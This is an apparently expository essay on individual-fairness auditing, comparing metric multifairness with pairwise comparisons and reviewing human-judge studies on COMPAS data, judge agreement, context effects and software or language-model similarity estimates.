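Complaints suit a bank that decides on loans every day and can afford a standing review committee. They protect pairs such as Ada and Ben directly, and nobody has to define a collection of comparisons. They work much less well for a college that admits students once a year, because the institution learns what is unfair by first treating people unfairly. With metric multifairness, the auditor finishes its work before anyone receives a score.

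Having the auditor name only one unfair pair also saves less work than it seems. To report that ten applicants include no unfair pair, an auditor has to consider all 45 pairs, or 450,000 over 10,000 rounds. Metric multifairness needed about 170,000 numerical judgements for 1,000 comparisons and a margin of 0.05. Random errors don't cancel either. If a different member of the three-person panel reviews each round, the fair predictors in the theorem are those that satisfy whoever is reviewing, so applicants like Ada and Ben must be treated almost identically whenever the reviewer is one of the two strict members.

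Comparisons are the better choice if the distance plausibly depends on a few recorded features, since the lender can then reuse the estimated distance for new applicants and new predictors. If the auditor considers things missing from the lender's records, such as a disability, comparisons work poorly but metric multifairness still works. Stakeholders' demands are most useful when the complaint is about order, such as a less qualified applicant getting the higher score, because no rule based on distances can forbid that.

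Metric multifairness remains the better choice for protecting large groups with a single round of questions, provided that the auditor's numbers are right on average. A lender may be able to get such numbers from yes-or-no answers. It could draw a gap uniformly at random between 0 and 2, ask the auditor whether a score gap of that size would be unfair for the pair, and record 0 if the answer is yes and 2 if it is no. If the pair's true distance is d, the gap is acceptable with probability d/2, so the recorded value is an unbiased estimate of d as long as the auditor judges hypothetical gaps as accurately as real ones.

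## What studies of human judges say about unbiased estimates

An estimate can be unbiased only relative to a true distance. Kim and colleagues' proof works for any distance, so it doesn't establish what makes a distance the true one. A regulator needs to settle that before it can decide who should sit on a panel or whether anyone can check the panel's estimates.

### What the answers are supposed to estimate

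A regulator could define the true distance between two applicants as the average answer that all adults in the country would give. A randomly chosen adult's answer is then unbiased by definition, even if that adult is prejudiced or confused. The remaining problems are the same as in any opinion poll. For example, volunteers from a survey website aren't a random sample of the country, and people who dislike the questions may refuse to answer. The regulator can measure such errors by comparing its panel with a larger and more carefully drawn one.

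This definition moves the moral question to the choice of population. Suppose Black adults make up 15% of the country and would put a set of pairs at an average distance of 0.2, while everyone else would put them at 0.4. The national average is 0.37, but a panel with equal numbers from both groups averages 0.30. The panel is biased if every adult's opinion should count equally but unbiased if the two groups should have equal weight, and data can't settle which weighting is right.

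Alternatively, the true distance may be a moral fact that doesn't depend on what anybody thinks. No survey could then show that a panel is unbiased, because there would be nothing to compare its answers with. If two panels give different averages for the same pairs, at least one is biased, but panels that agree may share the same bias. A random sample of the public would also have no special authority, so the regulator would have to choose judges for other reasons, such as their expertise or having no stake in the result, and defend the choice by argument.

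A lender could avoid both definitions by using the difference between two people's chances of repaying as the distance, which it can test against its records. But outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination, which is a main reason for wanting an auditor.

Asking about single people instead of pairs doesn't help either. In *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, Telukunta and Nadendla (2021) let an auditor judge what outcome each person deserves. If the auditor's scores for similar people differ by at most 0.02, and a predictor's score for each person differs from the auditor's by at most 0.05, then the predictor's scores for similar people differ by at most 0.12. They acknowledge that this guarantee is only as good as the auditor, who has to be "intrinsically unbiased".

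### Experiments on criminal risk

Most of the relevant experiments concern the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Several use records that the news organization ProPublica collected from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to learn a distance without asking about pairs. Twenty Americans who said they had served on a jury rated 200 defendants on a five-point scale for how likely they were to commit another crime within two years. The researchers assumed that defendants with similar ratings were similar people, and fitted Mahalanobis distances to the ratings of 140 defendants. On the other 60, they checked how often a distance was wrong about which of two defendants was closer to a third. The fitted distances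 did clearly better than the straight-line distance between records, but they were only slightly better at predicting ratings. When COMPAS scores replaced the human ratings, fitting reduced the error rate by at most five percentage points, from 35% to 30%.

These tests measure how well a distance reproduces the ratings. If the jurors exaggerated the risk from some group, a distance that reproduced the exaggeration would score better than one that corrected it.

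Researchers can compare risk ratings, unlike distances, with what happened later. The jurors' predictions were right 62.4% of the time. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, cite an earlier conclusion that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than online workers. In their own study, people and COMPAS judged defendants differently, but combining the two did not significantly improve the predictions.

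The jurors also differed greatly in how they acted on their ratings. On average they would have granted bail to 43% of the defendants they considered likely to reoffend, but individual jurors' rates ranged from 0% to 96%. "Likely" may have meant different things to different jurors, or they may have tolerated different amounts of risk.

The absolute difference between two people's ratings is a biased estimate of the distance between them, even if every rating is unbiased. Suppose two defendants both deserve a 3, and each independently gets a 2 or a 4 with equal probability. Their ratings are equal half the time and differ by two points the other half, so the average difference is one point (0.5 on the scale from 0 to 2), although the true distance is zero. Averaging many ratings of each person before subtracting reduces this bias.

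Jung and colleagues asked 43 undergraduates directly about pairs of defendants. Each student saw 50 random pairs from the Broward County data, including the defendants' race but not whether they had reoffended, and said whether the two deserved equal treatment. The students imposed 1,432 constraints, or about 33 each. Some sets of constraints were much harder to satisfy than others. With a slack of 0.3, error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points even among students who had imposed about 16 constraints each. Some of this variation may come from the pairs, since each student saw a random selection. Jung and colleagues also warn against drawing policy conclusions, because COMPAS didn't affect any of the students.

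Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 people 14 pairs of Maryland defendants. A formula had classified the defendants in each pair as highly similar, but an AI model had labeled one low-risk and the other high-risk. Among participants who saw only criminal histories, 54% of answers called the different labels fair. The share was 56% when the descriptions included race, 54% with sex and 58% with age, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

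In more than half of the answers, participants therefore accepted opposite labels for people whom the formula treated as nearly alike. Either they disagreed with the formula or they trusted the AI model's labels. Showing race had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that race made no difference. A standard 95% interval for the effect runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points, even before accounting for the 14 answers from each person. Participants could also earn a bonus for answers that matched "common sense", which may have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

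### Shah's two studies

Shah, whose theory describes how errors add up along a chain, also ran two studies on the Broward County data. In the similarity study, ten annotators judged whether a risk assessment system should treat the two people in a pair similarly, using 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants. Shah fitted a distance to the answers for each population.

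In the score-gap study, 30 Black and 30 white respondents each judged 200 pairs of defendants that the fitted distance counted as similar, for 12,000 answers in total. They saw both defendants' risk scores and said whether the gap between them was acceptable. The Black panel accepted 42% of the gaps and the white panel 50%. Shah also estimated each respondent's tolerance, roughly the largest gap size up to which the person accepted at least 90% of the gaps shown. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median tolerance was 0.035 in the Black panel and 0.060 in the white panel. The interval for the difference, −0.035 to 0.075, includes zero, but it also includes differences larger than either median, so the panels may well disagree.

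Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because each panel judged only defendants of its own race. The Black panel may have been stricter, or the gaps between the Black defendants may have been harder to justify. Nobody judged a pair with one Black and one white defendant, although such pairs matter most for discrimination between the groups.

The score-gap study comes closest to showing the auditor a random gap and recording the answer as 0 or 2. That procedure gives an unbiased distance only if the gap is chosen independently of the pair. The study took its gaps from a model's actual scores for the two defendants, so its answers don't provide unbiased distances.

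| Study | Judges | What they judged | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 former jurors | One defendant's risk | Five-point scale |
| Jung and colleagues | 43 undergraduates | Whether two defendants deserve equal treatment | Yes or no |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 234 online participants | Whether opposite risk labels are fair | Fair or unfair |
| Shah, similarity | 10 annotators | Whether a system should treat two defendants similarly | Yes or no |
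| Shah, score gaps | 60 online respondents | Whether a score gap is acceptable | Yes or no |

None of these studies asked anyone for a numerical distance between two people, so none tested whether such numbers are right on average. There seems to be no direct evidence for or against the central assumption that metric multifairness makes about the auditor.

### Agreement between judges

Shah measures agreement with Fleiss' κ, which compares how often two judges give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

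κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. The Black panel accepted 42% of the score gaps, so two random answers match with probability 0.42² + 0.58², or about 51%. Given that, the panel's κ of 0.40 means two members gave the same answer about 71% of the time. In the similarity study, κ was 0.549 for the African-American defendants and 0.512 for the Caucasian ones. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), which concerns gender bias in AI models, calls values between 0.68 and 0.71 "substantial".

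The value of κ doesn't show whether judges are biased, because people who share a prejudice agree with each other and unbiased judges can disagree. Suppose half of all pairs are at distance 0.4 and the other half at 1.6, and judges can answer only 0 or 2. In one panel, 20% of the members answer 2 for each pair at 0.4 and 80% answer 2 for each pair at 1.6. Their average answers equal the true distances, so the panel is unbiased even though its members disagree. In another panel, everyone picks the number nearer the true distance. They agree perfectly, but each answer is off by 0.4.

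| Panel | Average answer at distance 0.4 | Average answer at distance 1.6 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers vary in the right proportions | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| Everyone picks the nearer number | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The panel with perfect agreement is wrong about every pair, while the one with much lower agreement is unbiased. Shah's values could have come from either kind of panel. If the true distance is the average opinion of a population, disagreement is the spread of that opinion, and the average of a large enough random sample will still be close to the true distance.

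Majority votes can turn this harmless disagreement into bias. Shah fitted the distances to majority verdicts and counted ties as "not similar". Suppose ten judges rate a pair at distance 0.4, and each has a 20% chance of answering 2 and otherwise answers 0. Their answers are correct on average, but the verdict is 2 only when five or more of them answer 2. That happens 3.3% of the time, so the verdicts average about 0.07. A lender who wants unbiased estimates should therefore keep the individual answers.

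### The order of a pair and the pairs around it

Metric multifairness assumes that each pair has a single distance, which is the same in both directions and doesn't depend on which other pairs the auditor sees. Psychologists have long doubted that similarity has these properties. In an influential 1977 paper, Amos Tversky reported that people considered North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

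Such an asymmetry conflicts with the requirement that d(x,x') = d(x',x), but is fairly easy to handle. If the auditor's answer about two applicants is 0.3 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the regulator can define their distance as the average, 0.4, and choose the order at random. A fixed order causes bias, because if the forms always list the member of group P first, every comparison between P and Q may be off by 0.1 in the same direction.

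Tversky also argued that similarity depends on context. In one experiment, people chose which of three faces looked most like a neutral face. One was frowning, one was smiling, and the third was either frowning or smiling. When two of the faces were smiling, people chose the frowning face more often. Tversky proposed that they now sorted the faces into smiling and non-smiling, which made the frowning face seem closer to the neutral one.

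Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, used much larger samples to repeat this experiment and a similar one about countries, and found an average effect of 4.75%. But a second smiling face could also produce this effect by splitting the votes of people who find smiling faces more similar to the neutral one. Evers and Lakens therefore also had participants rank all three options, which prevents vote-splitting, and found no sign of the effect. This kind of context effect may not exist, and faces and countries are very different from loan applicants.

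If context does affect an auditor, it breaks two assumptions of the access model. Answers influenced by earlier pairs aren't independent, and the average answer for a pair may differ from its distance. Drawing extra pairs from a small minority could then change the auditor's answers about each pair, and reweighting the sample wouldn't correct the change. A regulator can test for context effects by showing the auditor the same few hundred pairs in both orders and among different sets of other pairs. This doesn't require knowing the true distance, so it works even if the distance is a moral fact.

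### Similarities from software

Because human answers are expensive, many researchers use software to compute similarities. The simplest method treats people as similar if their records are. Common fairness audits compare each person's score with those of the k people whose records are closest. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows that small changes in the data can alter an audit's result even when no score changes. If each record may shift by up to ε, a person is certain to keep the same neighbors if the nearest outsider is more than 4ε farther away than the farthest neighbor. In an audit that averages over five neighbors, replacing one can change a person's result by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stable neighbors may also be the wrong ones, as when a talented engineering student should count as similar to a finance student despite their different records.

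Software can compare texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used them to match each of 1,273 medical exam questions with the most similar other question. A language model got 84% right when it answered the questions in these pairs, with instructions to treat similar cases alike, and 68% when it answered them one at a time. This shows that the whole procedure helps with exams, but it doesn't test whether the embeddings agree with doctors about which cases are similar.

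Other methods extend a limited number of human judgments to new pairs. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, generated pairs of online comments that differ in the demographic group they mention. Online workers judged whether a filter for toxic comments should treat the two alike, and a classifier learned to predict their answers for the remaining pairs. The workers agreed that more than 75% of the generated pairs should be treated alike, so up to a quarter would have been mistaken constraints without a human check. Simple word replacement can, for example, turn "white house" into "black house". After a random first batch, the workers judged the pairs the classifier was least sure about. This reduces the number of labels needed, but the pairs aren't a random sample, so their average is a poor guide to a whole comparison.

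*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a few known similarities between members of a network and trains a model to predict more. The model tends to propose only people who already have a known similarity to someone, so the method also adds some links at random. If only 1% of all pairs are similar, about 198 of every 200 random links are wrong. Like other underestimates of distance, these errors reduce accuracy but not fairness. Missing a similar pair is a greater risk, because nothing then limits how differently the two people are treated. Salganik and colleagues nevertheless report consistent improvements in fairness on six real networks.

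Language models can also answer the auditor's questions. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared several models with people who judged whether allocations of resources were acceptable. The models gave the same answer as an individual person 55% to 67% of the time. Some mismatch is unavoidable because people disagree with each other. If three of four people accept an allocation, a single answer can match at most 75% of them. The models did best in the cases where a lender needs the least help, when an allocation was unusually small or large and people largely agreed.

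In *From Individuals to Interactions*, two models judged stories on three measures of gender bias and matched the majority of four human annotators 69% to 86% of the time. Their accuracy hardly changed over four runs, which suggests that they repeated many of the same mistakes. If so, asking a model again would not cancel its error, just as asking a single auditor again would not cancel that auditor's fixed personal shift.

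A lender can still use such estimates safely if people judge a random sample of pairs in each comparison. The lender averages the machine's estimate, m(x,x'), over a very large number of pairs in the comparison and adds the average of Δ − m over the pairs that people judged. The machine's errors, whatever they are, cancel on average because m enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the human answers have a variance of 0.25 and the differences Δ − m have a variance of 0.10, the lender needs 40% as many human judgments for the same precision, or about 660 instead of 1,650 in the earlier example. A poor machine estimate can increase the variance and therefore the number of judgments needed. The method does not reduce bias in the human answers.
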